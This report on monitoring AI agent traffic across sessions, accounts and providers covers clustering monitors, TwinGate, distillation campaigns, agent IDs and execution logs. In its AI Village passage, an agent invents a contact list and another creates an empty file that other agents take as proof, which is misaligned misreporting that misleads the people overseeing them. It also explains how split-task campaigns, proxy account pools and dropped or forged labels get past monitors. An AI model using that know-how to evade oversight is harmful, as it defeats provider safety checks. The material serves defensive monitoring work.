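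Current models can read very long texts, so one option is to give them every session at once. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with a benchmark from April 2026. The benchmark has two sets of 54 scenarios, and each scenario gives an agent a role, such as customer support, and written rules that define a violation. In the first set, the signs of an attack are scattered through a lot of other text. The second set uses milder wording, and in 12 of its scenarios no session reveals the attack by itself.

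Azarafrooz compared a monitor that judged each session separately with one that read the log of all sessions. Both lost about half their recall between the first set and the second, even though the log fit easily within the model's context window. Only a third monitor, which kept just the 50 messages ranked most informative, had recall that held up on both sets. This is consistent with the single-session tests, where a monitor working from selected quotes had the best timing on split tasks.

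The evidence is still limited. Azarafrooz used only Anthropic's Claude models and first-draft prompts, and warns against treating the scores as detection rates for real traffic. A single detection among the 12 hardest scenarios changes recall on them by about eight percentage points.

The benchmark also covers sessions that affect each other without sharing a conversation. An agent may save a file in one session, and a different agent may read it in the next. The provider receives the file's text in the later request but often has no record of which session produced it.

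### Clustering conversations from many accounts

When a campaign may use many accounts, the monitor has to search everyone's traffic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, do this with online clustering, which groups similar conversations as they arrive. Each cluster has a centroid, an embedding that represents roughly the average of its members. In simplified form, the procedure is:

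```
for each request x, including its conversation so far:
    s = suspicion score of x, from 0 to 1
    e = embedding of x
    j = the cluster whose centroid is most similar to e
    if no cluster exists or the similarity < routing threshold:
        j = a new cluster with centroid e
    else:
        update the centroid of j with e
    store x and s in cluster j, leaving out duplicates
    if s is high or cluster j has enough evidence from other sessions:
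        show x and the most suspicious entries in j to a language model
        allow or refuse x, as the model decides
    else:
        allow x
```

The suspicion score comes from a standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time. The matching step uses this formula:

```
j* = the j that maximizes ⟨e, c_j⟩
```

Here c_j is the centroid of cluster j, and ⟨e, c_j⟩ is the inner product, which the program calculates by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the new request had the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and two clusters had the centroids (1, 0) and (0, 1). The inner products would be 0.6 and 0.8, so the second cluster would be the better match. With a routing threshold of 0.7, the request would join that cluster, but with a threshold of 0.9 it would start a new one.

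A cluster has enough evidence when it contains at least k earlier conversations with scores above a minimum and its k highest scores add up to more than a threshold. If k is 3, the minimum is 0.4 and the threshold is 1.5, then three conversations with scores of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 trigger a review because they add up to 1.65. A standard monitor that refused only requests scoring above 0.8 would have let all three through.

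The reviewing language model is told to give repetition across sessions more weight than repetition within one session. It is also told not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities or how to fix them.

Clusters are necessary because comparing every pair of conversations would take too long. If the provider has stored N conversations and each embedding contains d numbers, rebuilding all the groups for every new request takes time proportional to dN², while comparing only the new request with every stored conversation takes time proportional to dN. Finding the nearest of M cluster centroids takes time proportional to dM, plus a little more to sort the results.

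For a million stored conversations, the first approach requires about 500 billion comparisons, the second a million, and the third only 1,000 if the conversations form 1,000 clusters. Review by a language model is much slower than a comparison, but few requests need review. For about 99% of traffic, the total delay stayed close to that of the standard monitor alone.

As with blocking in record linkage, evidence in a different group is easy to miss. Six people tested successive versions of the monitor for two months and found that related activity sometimes ended up in neighboring clusters, so the final version draws on several nearby clusters. They also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. To address this, the final version shows the language model only the most suspicious entries, without duplicates.

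### Results in simulated traffic

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested the monitor on a mixture of harmful and harmless conversations. For the harmful ones, a supervising model gave parts of cybersecurity exercises to other agents, each working in a separate conversation. These exercises are legitimate practice, but the researchers treated them as prohibited for the test. The harmless conversations came from public recordings of agents writing software and using websites. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

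| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | clustering, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | standard, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Recall is the share of campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which it refused anything.

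Clustering helps in every comparison, but the false positive rate would be a serious problem for a large provider. At 1.47%, the monitor with clustering would refuse 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. If ten campaigns were hidden among a million conversations and recall stayed the same, it would catch six or seven of them and refuse about 2,200 harmless conversations for each one caught. The standard monitor would catch five or six at the same false positive rate.

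Recall might also be lower in practice, because real campaigns are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that the advantage of clustering narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The figures in the table don't show this clearly, since the false positive rates differ between the two traffic levels, but it makes sense because each cluster picks up more unrelated conversations that look similar as traffic grows.

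Counting a campaign as caught after one refusal can also make both monitors look more effective than they are. A monitor with an independent 8% chance of refusing each request would catch 57% of ten-request campaigns. One refusal may not stop a campaign that can continue under other accounts, so the timing of the refusal also matters. At the more sensitive setting, the researchers' measure of the delay before refusal was 25.4 harmful steps with clustering, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor with 68.3% recall.

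The two months of testing give more direct evidence that the links themselves are useful. Testers made over 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens, then leveled off. The monitor also caught people who repeatedly tried to get around the model's rules, because they reused variants of the same request under different user IDs.

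### Matching requests without account data

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) ignores account data and treats the provider's traffic as one stream of anonymous requests. The system uses two encoders, models that turn text into embeddings. One is an ordinary encoder whose embeddings reflect a request's literal content. The researchers trained the other to recognize requests that serve the same harmful goal, even if they are about different subjects.

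The training and test data contain 3.62 million requests, including harmless-looking questions derived from 8,681 harmful goals. Training moves the embeddings of questions with the same harmful goal closer together and pushes harmless requests away from them. It never pulls harmless requests toward each other, because that could crowd them together near the harmful ones.

When a request arrives, TwinGate first uses the ordinary encoder to look for an earlier request that means nearly the same thing. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses the specially trained encoder to find the most similar earlier request, and blocks the new one if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The first check is meant to protect common harmless questions, which might otherwise be blocked for matching earlier copies of themselves.

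TwinGate blocked at least one question for more than 76% of the harmful goals in the test and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a test with one set of questions per goal, the first block came, on average, at question 2.65. Requiring two similar earlier requests instead of one reduced recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%.

The false positive rate is much lower than the 1.47% for clustering, but it is measured per request instead of per conversation. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent, a conversation with eight requests has a 1.6% chance of at least one wrong refusal. The two systems also had different tests. TwinGate's test requests were short questions and instructions, not the long contexts that agents send, so the results don't establish which system would work better on agent traffic.

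TwinGate is fast enough for heavy traffic. It handled more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors, about eight times as many as safety filters based on larger language models. Its memory is more limited, since one processor with 40 gigabytes can hold only up to 6 million past requests. That memory would fill in about an hour at 1,700 requests per second, or in almost three days at about 25 calls per second, the average rate of Microsoft's research agent.

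Sun and colleagues make the memory last longer by merging similar entries and deleting those that have gone longest without a match. Detection still worked well when the memory had space for only a quarter of the traffic, but declined noticeably at 15%. A provider looking for campaigns that run for weeks would therefore need more storage or a way to discard most harmless requests.

### Similar subjects and shared actors

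TwinGate can block a request because it seems to serve the same goal as an earlier one, without any evidence that the same person sent both. Clustering has a similar weakness, since it can show that many accounts are doing related things but not that one person or group controls them.

Ordinary users often look coordinated. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives the example of hundreds of students working on the same problems at the same time because of a homework deadline. A company's scripts may also send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. So a monitor that searches for unusually coordinated groups will always find some among ordinary users.

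In the payment-software example, clustering would probably group the other shop's request, N1, with the main session. This grouping is correct because both agents are upgrading payment software. It becomes a false merge only if the monitor treats the cluster as the work of one actor.

Security work makes this mistake more likely. Suppose a serious flaw in widely used payment software becomes public, and hundreds of companies ask their agents to check whether they are affected. Many of the conversations might seem slightly suspicious, and they would fall into one cluster despite coming from different accounts. This pattern triggers a review in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' system. The reviewing model might correctly classify the work as defensive, but an attacker could ask for the same checks.

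The opposite mistake is to separate related activities because their subjects differ. The false job applicants' cover letters and interview questions might fall into different clusters, even if the same people sent them. A lower similarity threshold would group more of these conversations together, but it would also include more honest applicants.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* concludes that a lasting defense needs a feature whose distribution differs between campaigns and harmless groups. Subject matter does not meet this requirement if ordinary users ask about the same things. A payment card used by dozens of accounts under different names may be better evidence, although a company might legitimately pay for several accounts with one card.

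Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that request logs alone cannot always show who combines the answers to separate requests.

### How Anthropic linked activity in real cases

Anthropic has published several reports on campaigns that it linked across sessions or accounts. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one that Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team identified and disrupted. According to a summary by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets around the world, and outside software divided the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary security checks. Anthropic discovered the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

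Azarafrooz adds that the agent carried out roughly 80 to 90% of the intrusion. Since Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the harder part was probably recognizing that sessions with innocent explanations were part of the same operation.

The largest published cases involve distillation, the training of one model on another model's outputs. The technique is common and legitimate, but Anthropic prohibits using its models for it without permission. In three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, Chinese AI labs generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst would be little evidence of distillation, but Anthropic received variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

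Anthropic also had evidence that didn't depend on the subject of the prompts. In the campaign it attributes to DeepSeek, the accounts shared payment methods and had identical traffic patterns with coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was distributing the work among them. To help identify who was responsible, Anthropic traced request metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in another campaign, matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For the third campaign, which it attributes to MiniMax, Anthropic also checked the timing against the company's public product plans.

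Linking accounts doesn't always identify a single actor, because many accounts belong to proxy services that resell access to Claude. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. A provider that treated all of the service's traffic as one campaign would wrongly group a huge number of unrelated requests together.

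A proxy service can also cause false splits if it sends an agent's successive requests through different accounts and the provider matches repeated text only within each account.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs. The largest, linked to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic says Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts, and after Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so requests from the same pool did not necessarily come from the same organization.

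The number of accounts attributed to a campaign also depends on the period covered and on which links the provider accepts. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that actors linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The September report covers a different period and gives no account total for Alibaba. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but it gives no error rate.

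The person who writes a prompt may not know that it reaches the provider. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi models. Linking the accounts could expose Moonshot's role, but the requests contained the work of many unrelated people, including a company engineer's internal code and passwords.

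Even a correctly linked account may not belong to the person using it. In one case from the September report, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A monitor that grouped requests by account would have mixed the company's requests with the criminals'. The provider would have needed to notice that use of the key had changed, and then avoid blaming the company for the criminals' activity.

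In response to such cases, Anthropic tries to attribute proxy accounts to a specific organization instead of banning each account separately. It looks for irregular activity in metadata and runs classifiers that detect attempts to extract Claude's abilities. These classifiers alone would miss much of an account pool. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) points out that content-based alarms identify only the accounts whose questions reveal the extraction, usually a minority of the pool.

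The same paper quotes a provider that reports banning tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate refers to accounts, a provider with a million legitimate accounts could wrongly ban up to 1,000 of them. Outsiders can't easily judge the methods, because providers do not explain how their tools for linking accounts work. When Anthropic sees signs of unauthorized resale or use from an unsupported country, it can also require users to verify their identity, which gives it evidence that isn't in the request log.

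## Identifiers that agents and developers attach to requests

An agent's harness assembles each request, so it can attach a label that identifies the run the request belongs to. The provider can then group the requests in its log by label, without comparing their text, timing or subject. A random 128-bit identifier is only 32 hexadecimal characters long, and two runs are very unlikely to get the same one by chance. The provider still has to get developers to send labels and decide how far to trust them.

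### What a label can name

| Identifier | What it names | In the payment-software example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | The person or business that a request serves | The web shop | Which of the shop's agents sent the request |
| Agent product | The software and its version | The coding framework | Whose copy of the software it is |
| Running instance | One running copy of an agent | The subagent that reads test results | What started it |
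| Session | One chain of requests with a shared context | M1 to M6 | Which other sessions belong to the task |
| Parent | The agent or session that started this one | The main session, for A1 to A3 | The order of the requests |

When two shops reach the provider through one reseller, an end-user identifier is enough to tell M5 from N1, the other shop's similar request. It can't separate the requests of two agents that one shop runs at once. A product identifier can't even separate the two shops, because both use the same framework.

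### Fields that would join all eleven requests

In the payment-software example, the harness could join the whole task by sending four short fields with every request.

| Requests | Provider | Run | Session | Parent session | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 to M6 | first | shop-42 | main | none | 1 to 6 |
| A1 to A3 | first | shop-42 | tests | main | 1 to 3 |
| B1 and B2 | second | shop-42 | review | main | 1 and 2 |

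The harness keeps the session ID "main" when it compacts the context, so M5 can still be linked to M4 even though their texts differ. The subagent's requests can also be linked to the rest, even though they use a separate key. The step numbers give the order of the requests, and a gap in the numbers means a request is missing.

Eleven requests form 55 pairs. Session IDs alone join 19 of these: 15 in the main session, three among A1 to A3, and one between B1 and B2. The run ID joins all 55, but only for someone who can see both providers' logs. With the run ID, the first provider can join all 36 pairs in its own log, of which text matching found only 10, and the second provider can join the one pair in its log. The other 18 pairs have one request in each log.

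Parent IDs could also link each session to its task, as the run ID does, since following them upward from any session leads to the main one. But if subagents start subagents of their own and one session lacks its parent ID, that session and every session below it can't be linked to the task this way. A missing run ID affects only the session that lacks it. However, run IDs alone don't show which agent started which.

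### Proposals for agent IDs

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and various co-authors proposed such labels in three papers between January 2024 and January 2025. They meant the labels mainly for the people and companies an agent deals with, such as banks and phone companies, and less for a provider sorting its own log.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes that the company running an agent or its model attach an identifier to some of the agent's outputs. For a request to another company's service, a simple header would be enough. Someone has to choose which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and how specific it is. It could show only that an AI agent was involved, or identify a particular agent.

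The identifier could also link to an agent card, which might describe the underlying system (its test results and past incidents), the particular agent (its goals, tools and permissions, and whether a person or another agent started it), and the people and companies responsible. If a regulator received reports of a financial scam, it could match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the company running the agent to investigate the agent or shut it down. Chan, Ezell and colleagues want the amount of detail to depend on the risk and call for more research before anyone adopts these measures.

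*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses on IDs for instances. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one context window, and its ID consists of a unique identifier plus other information. The paper also covers when an instance should get a new ID. A saved conversation keeps its ID when the user reloads it. If the user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch needs its own ID with a link to the ancestor. These rules would settle how to interpret forks that text matching can only link to an earlier conversation.

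In a scam described by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, an agent creates several subagents, possibly on different companies' models, and each makes scam calls through a phone service. The phone company records each subagent's ID, and investigators follow the ancestor links from those IDs back to the original agent and its user. They concede that police might also trace the network addresses, so the IDs might only save time here.

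*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) compares agent IDs with existing tools. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets someone give an app limited access to an account through a token. Each token works for one service, so it can't link an agent's activity across several. It also can't link a subagent to the agent that created it. Network addresses change, and unrelated people share them. The paper combines agent IDs with identity binding, which connects an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when needed, for example in a legal case.

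### Limits of the proposals

The three papers report no trial of an ID system, and they acknowledge difficulties with adoption. Incentives are weak because an ID mostly benefits the other party, and an ID is useful only if other parties recognize it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that services could limit how often agents without IDs may use them, and that governments could require IDs for large financial transactions. But they recommend only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs would still have access.

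Requiring IDs might also lead services to shut out people who run their own agents, unless those people had an easy way to get IDs. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a possible model in Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing the certificates that websites need for secure connections.

Someone could steal an ID, or its owner could lend it out. An innocent user might then be accused and lack the expertise to show that the ID system had failed, so Chan, Kolt and colleagues say that investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence. They say a secure system must prevent three things: changing an ID in transit, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections deal with the first and digital signatures with the second. To prevent the third, the system has to tie the ID cryptographically to what the agent produced.

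A certificate attached to an ID can mislead even when it is genuine. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite evidence from 2009 that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. TRUSTe often hadn't checked the sites' policies, and the seal seems to have appealed most to sites that people had reason to distrust.

Users can also break the links between instances by copying the text of an old conversation into a new one, which leaves no record of the connection. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that a company could recover the connection by looking for similarities between the inputs to a user's different instances, though they consider this invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high. Labels were meant to make this kind of inference unnecessary.

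### End-user identifiers

Providers already accept some labels, mostly ones that identify end users. OpenAI's safety identifier is a string that developers can send with each request to indicate which of their users it serves. Its *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the user's username or email address, which produces a stable code that doesn't contain either. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can send a session ID instead, so the field may identify either a person or a single visit.

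Developers don't have to send a safety identifier, but they have a practical reason to. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI warns an organization whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the whole organization's access to GPT-5. With safety identifiers, OpenAI can block one end user instead. This is a stronger incentive than anything in Chan and co-authors' proposals, because the developer benefits directly.

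OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier. If a developer's bug gave two customers the same identifier, a violation by either would block both. And blocking works only if the developer prevents the blocked person from opening a new account.

The safety identifier replaced the older "user" field. OpenAI also lists its prompt cache key, which helps it reuse computation for similar requests, as a replacement for that field. A developer might use one cache key per conversation or the same key for thousands of people, so a monitor that assumed requests with the same key came from the same session would wrongly merge separate sessions.

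Anthropic has a similar optional field for an end user's ID, which it may use to help detect abuse, and asks developers to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. Some developers reach several providers through one gateway. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a single setting that sends OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta an identifier for the end user behind a request. If all of them receive the same value, they could track that person across providers by comparing logs.

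### Session and subagent identifiers

Coding agents that label their requests make their steps easier to link. Claude Code sends session and subagent identifiers, plus a parent identifier when one subagent has started another. According to Anthropic, recent versions can also give each user prompt a random ID and attach it to every request that serves the prompt, including those from subagents.

If the developer in the payment-software example asked for the upgrade in one message, every Claude Code request in the task would have the same prompt ID. A later message asking for a redesign of the home page would get a new ID, even in the same session, so an analyst could separate the two tasks without guessing from their subjects. But many tasks take several prompts, so a prompt ID often covers only part of a task.

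Another header gives the running time of each tool call whose result is in the request, excluding time spent waiting for permission. A provider can use it to tell whether a slow command or an absent developer caused a gap between requests, whereas arrival times show only the gap's total length. Claude Code sends these headers by default when it connects directly to Anthropic. Someone has to turn them on for connections through a company's own gateway, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, and users can turn them off for any type of connection.

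NVIDIA's Dynamo recognizes its own session and parent-session labels, as well as those that Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode already send. An agent can mark its session as finished, so the operator doesn't have to infer this from inactivity. The agent usually doesn't know that a step was its last until the reply arrives, so it has to send the marker in a separate, nearly empty request. An agent that crashes would never send the marker.

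The meaning of these labels can change between versions. In NVIDIA's older page, *Agent Tracing*, a session ID covers a whole run, and a trajectory ID covers one chain of reasoning within it. In the newer documentation, a session ID covers only one chain. Grouping both kinds of records by session ID would therefore produce complete tasks from the older records and fragments of tasks from the newer ones. The older page also warns that Dynamo's traces are "best-effort profiling data, not an audit log". They include the names of the tools an agent called but not the arguments.

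### Identifiers that the provider issues

Identifiers are more reliable when the provider creates them. When a developer lets OpenAI store a conversation, OpenAI issues response and conversation IDs that link each new request directly to the earlier ones. This feature is optional, and Codex doesn't use it.

When a provider hosts an agent, it can record more because it runs the harness as well as the model. OpenAI's *Agents* documents a service in which every agent, session and turn has an ID. When an agent starts a subagent, the record identifies the requesting agent and includes the instructions, in plain or encrypted form. Records of later messages identify both sender and recipient. The service can also record a command's text, working folder and running time, and whether it succeeded.

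If the payment-software agent ran on this service, OpenAI would have a record that the main agent started the subagent for the test results, without relying on the developer to send the label. But the record would cover only activity on the platform. Developers can give a hosted agent functions that run on their own machines, and if one of these sent B1 and B2 to another company's model, OpenAI would see only the function call and its result. Moving agents onto a provider's platform also makes customers more dependent on that provider.

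### Labels that follow an agent into its tools

Many agents use outside tools through MCP, the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Until July 2026, an agent's software first opened a session with a tool server, which returned a session ID that the software included in every later call. The current version removes both the opening exchange and the ID so that any copy of a server can handle any call without shared storage. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request now carries its protocol version and the client's capabilities. The client should also identify itself, though this is not required.

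Tool servers have therefore lost a label that joined an agent's calls. The loss is small for a model provider, because the ID covered only the link between one client and one server and usually didn't reach the model. Its replacement may even help the provider. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a shopping server creates a basket and returns its ID, and the model passes that ID back when it adds an item. The provider now receives the ID in the text and could use it, like a rare file path, to connect two sessions that work on the same basket. But the ID identifies the basket rather than the agent, so two unrelated agents that share a basket would also match.

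Trace context is a better label for following an agent from one service to the next. It is a web standard for passing along two identifiers, one for the whole trace and one for the step that made the call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has standardized the names of the fields that carry them. A trace can begin in the agent's application, continue through a tool server to whatever that server calls, and appear as a single tree in the operator's monitoring software. MCP requests go to tools, so the model provider normally doesn't receive the trace identifiers.

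OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names for such records. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* says that monitoring code should fill in a conversation ID when one is readily available, and that developers who manage the conversation history themselves may add one. Its conventions for agents, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still have the status "Development". These records normally go to the deployer's monitoring system, and the provider sees them only if the deployer shares them.

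The table compares the main labels. For labels that developers or agents set, the documentation describes no check that they are true.

| Label | Who sets it | Who sees it | Optional? | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety identifier, Anthropic user ID | Developer | Provider | Yes | No |
| Claude Code session and agent headers | Agent software | Provider or gateway | Users can turn off the extra headers | No |
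| Dynamo session ID | Agent software | Whoever runs the model server | Yes | No |
| OpenAI response and conversation IDs | OpenAI | OpenAI and developer | Yes | OpenAI issues them |
| Hosted agent and session IDs | Provider | Provider and developer | No, for agents on the service | Provider issues them |
| MCP session ID, until July 2026 | Tool server | Tool server and agent software | No, once issued | Server issues it |
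| MCP client name | Agent software | Tool server | Recommended | No |
| Trace context | Calling software | Services that receive it | Yes | No |
| OpenTelemetry conversation ID | Monitoring code or developer | Deployer | Yes | No |

### Gaps that arise by accident

A label that an agent attaches to a request may not reach the provider. Anthropic allows a company's gateway to read Claude Code's session and subagent headers without forwarding them. If the gateway doesn't forward them, the company can still group requests by these headers, but the provider can't.

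Gateways can also cause a label to separate requests it was meant to group. A bug report on Vercel's forum, *AI Gateway*, describes how the gateway copied an Anthropic user ID into OpenAI's safety identifier. OpenAI rejected the request because the value was longer than the 64-character limit. The gateway then retried with Vercel's own key and reported success. OpenAI would have received that request under Vercel's account instead of the customer's.

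Sometimes agents don't pass an identifier to one another, even when one team controls them all and nobody has a reason to hide anything. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which five agents record their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry. Each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs afterwards. The researchers say that passing trace context from agent to agent would let people follow a request directly.

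Voluntary labels can fill all of these gaps, and common names would make this easier. In *Grouping requests into conversations using an API gateway*, a user of the code editor Cursor asks for conversation, agent and parent-agent IDs on requests to servers that users choose. The post gives "thread-id" as Codex's label, while NVIDIA's software looks for "session-id". NVIDIA runs an automated test to catch label changes as coding agents evolve.

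No published figures seem to show what share of API requests carry a session or parent ID. The MCP project counts nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, which suggests a change to the defaults in widely used software could spread quickly. But downloads include repeated automatic installations and don't show whether anyone fills in the optional fields. So far, identifiers seem to have spread mainly where they help the people who send them, by tracking costs, speeding up responses or protecting a developer's account from one customer's misuse.

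Wider adoption would also make a missing label more informative. Suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful and every harmful session omits the label. If half of the harmless sessions omit it too, an unlabeled session has a 0.2% chance of being harmful. If only 1% of the harmless sessions omit it, the chance rises to about 9%. That could justify a closer look, though most unlabeled sessions would still be harmless.

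### Deliberate concealment

Someone who wants to hide a connection between requests can leave out a voluntary label or send a false one. False labels can cause two kinds of error, which need different remedies. Copying another party's label causes a false merge, in which one party's activity is attributed to another. Using a new label for each piece of work causes false splits, in which one party's activity appears to come from several.

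Authentication addresses copying. If the provider issues a signed session token and checks it on each request, an outsider can't invent a valid token for someone else's session. Recent identity standards provide part of this. MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and on OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's standard for signing in. Since July 2026, the agent's software has had to check which authorization server is named as the source of a response, following the IETF's RFC 9207. It also must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.

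These rules protect a user's permission for an app to use a service. They don't identify the run, so ten runs of one agent could use the same permission and look alike. Authentication also shows only that someone holds a credential, so the criminals in Anthropic's September report who used a company's stolen API key would have passed an authentication check.

A signed token doesn't prevent anyone from opening a new account and getting another token. Identity binding makes each new identity harder to get, and Chan, Wei and colleagues discuss it as a defense against Sybil attacks, in which one person pretends to be many. OpenAI similarly suggests that developers generally require users to register and log in, possibly through an existing account such as Gmail, and says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

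How much the cost of a new identity deters someone depends on what the account is worth to them. In the three distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 24,000 accounts generated over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 each. At $10 per identity, those accounts would have cost $240,000, or about 1.5 cents per exchange. A company trying to copy a leading model might well pay that, but a student who wants to try an agent for an afternoon might not pay $10.

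## Logs kept outside the model provider

Even when labels link its requests, a provider has no record of events that never reach it. In the payment-software example, the deployer's harness handles all eleven requests, including the two that go to the second provider, and runs the small model that compacts the context after M4. If the harness kept a log, it would contain the whole trajectory in order, and nobody would have to infer how the requests are linked.

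### What each party can record

Suppose the agent then switches the shop's live payments to the new software. The model proposes the command, the harness asks the developer for permission, and the developer approves it nine seconds later. The harness sends the command to the payment company, which makes the change before the connection times out. The agent's next request contains only an error message, so someone reading the model provider's log would probably conclude that the switch had failed.

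The table shows what each party could record about this work.

| Event | Model provider | Deployer | Payment company | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to another provider | No | Yes | No | If it passes through |
| The developer's approval | Only if a later request mentions it | Yes | No | No |
| The command | As the model proposed it | As the harness sent it | As it arrived | Usually not |
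| Whether payments switched | Only what the next request reports | Only what the payment company reports | Yes | No |

The payment company has the best evidence of what happened, and services like it have their own reasons to keep logs. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues point out that tool providers can study such records to make their interfaces harder to abuse. If an agent runs an open model on its owner's hardware, no model provider receives its requests, so the tool services may hold the only outside record.

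An approval is harder to interpret than a transaction. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that people who face a stream of requests start to approve them by reflex. They recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. The time a review needs depends on the request, so nine seconds might be enough for a change of font but probably not for a change to a live payment system.

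### From activity logs to execution chains

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed activity logs, which record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, such as its tool calls, memory use and reasoning. The proposal doesn't fix the level of detail. A log might contain only summaries or actions above a certain significance, while a regulator might require a complete record from an agent in a high-risk setting. Chan and colleagues also want some logs kept long after the agent is gone, because harm can appear late and because a user may start a second agent to continue the first one's work.

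They use "deployer" more broadly than this report does, to include companies that serve a model to others. Part of their proposal therefore describes records that a model provider could already keep. Their proposed log at the tool service adds the most to those records.

Reid and colleagues recommend execution-chain logging that covers a whole system of agents. The logs include each agent's actions, messages between agents, changes in their state, intermediate outputs and the relevant context. Every running copy of an agent needs its own ID, linked to a named owner. Reid and colleagues also suggest recording how an agent interpreted a message, so that an investigator can find where a misunderstanding began. AIUC-1, an industry standard for AI agents, already requires execution-chain logging.

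The two proposals differ mainly in emphasis. Chan and colleagues ask how much data anyone should collect and who should see it. Reid and colleagues start with a company that controls all its agents, where collecting everything is less contentious, and ask whether the company could find the cause of a failure. Even a complete log may not reveal the cause, because harm can come from many individually reasonable actions. In that case, no single step is decisive, and investigators can attribute the harm only to the agents as a group.

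One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a fitting name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have made the mistake much easier to spot.

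### The fields an investigator needs

The table combines fields from both proposals with some that the payment-software example calls for.

| Field | Question it helps answer | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Run, session and parent IDs | Which agent acted, and what started it? | Deployer |
| Time and step number | In what order did things happen? | Every party |
| Model requested and model that answered | Which model chose this step? | Deployer and gateway |
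| Instructions, context and compaction summaries | What information did the agent have? | Deployer |
| Messages between agents | What did one agent ask another to do? | Deployer |
| Tool call with its arguments | What did the agent try to do? | Deployer |
| Transaction number and result | Did the action take effect? | Tool service |
| Permission in force at that moment | Was the agent allowed to do it? | Deployer |
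| Approver, what they saw and time taken | Did a person really review it? | Deployer |
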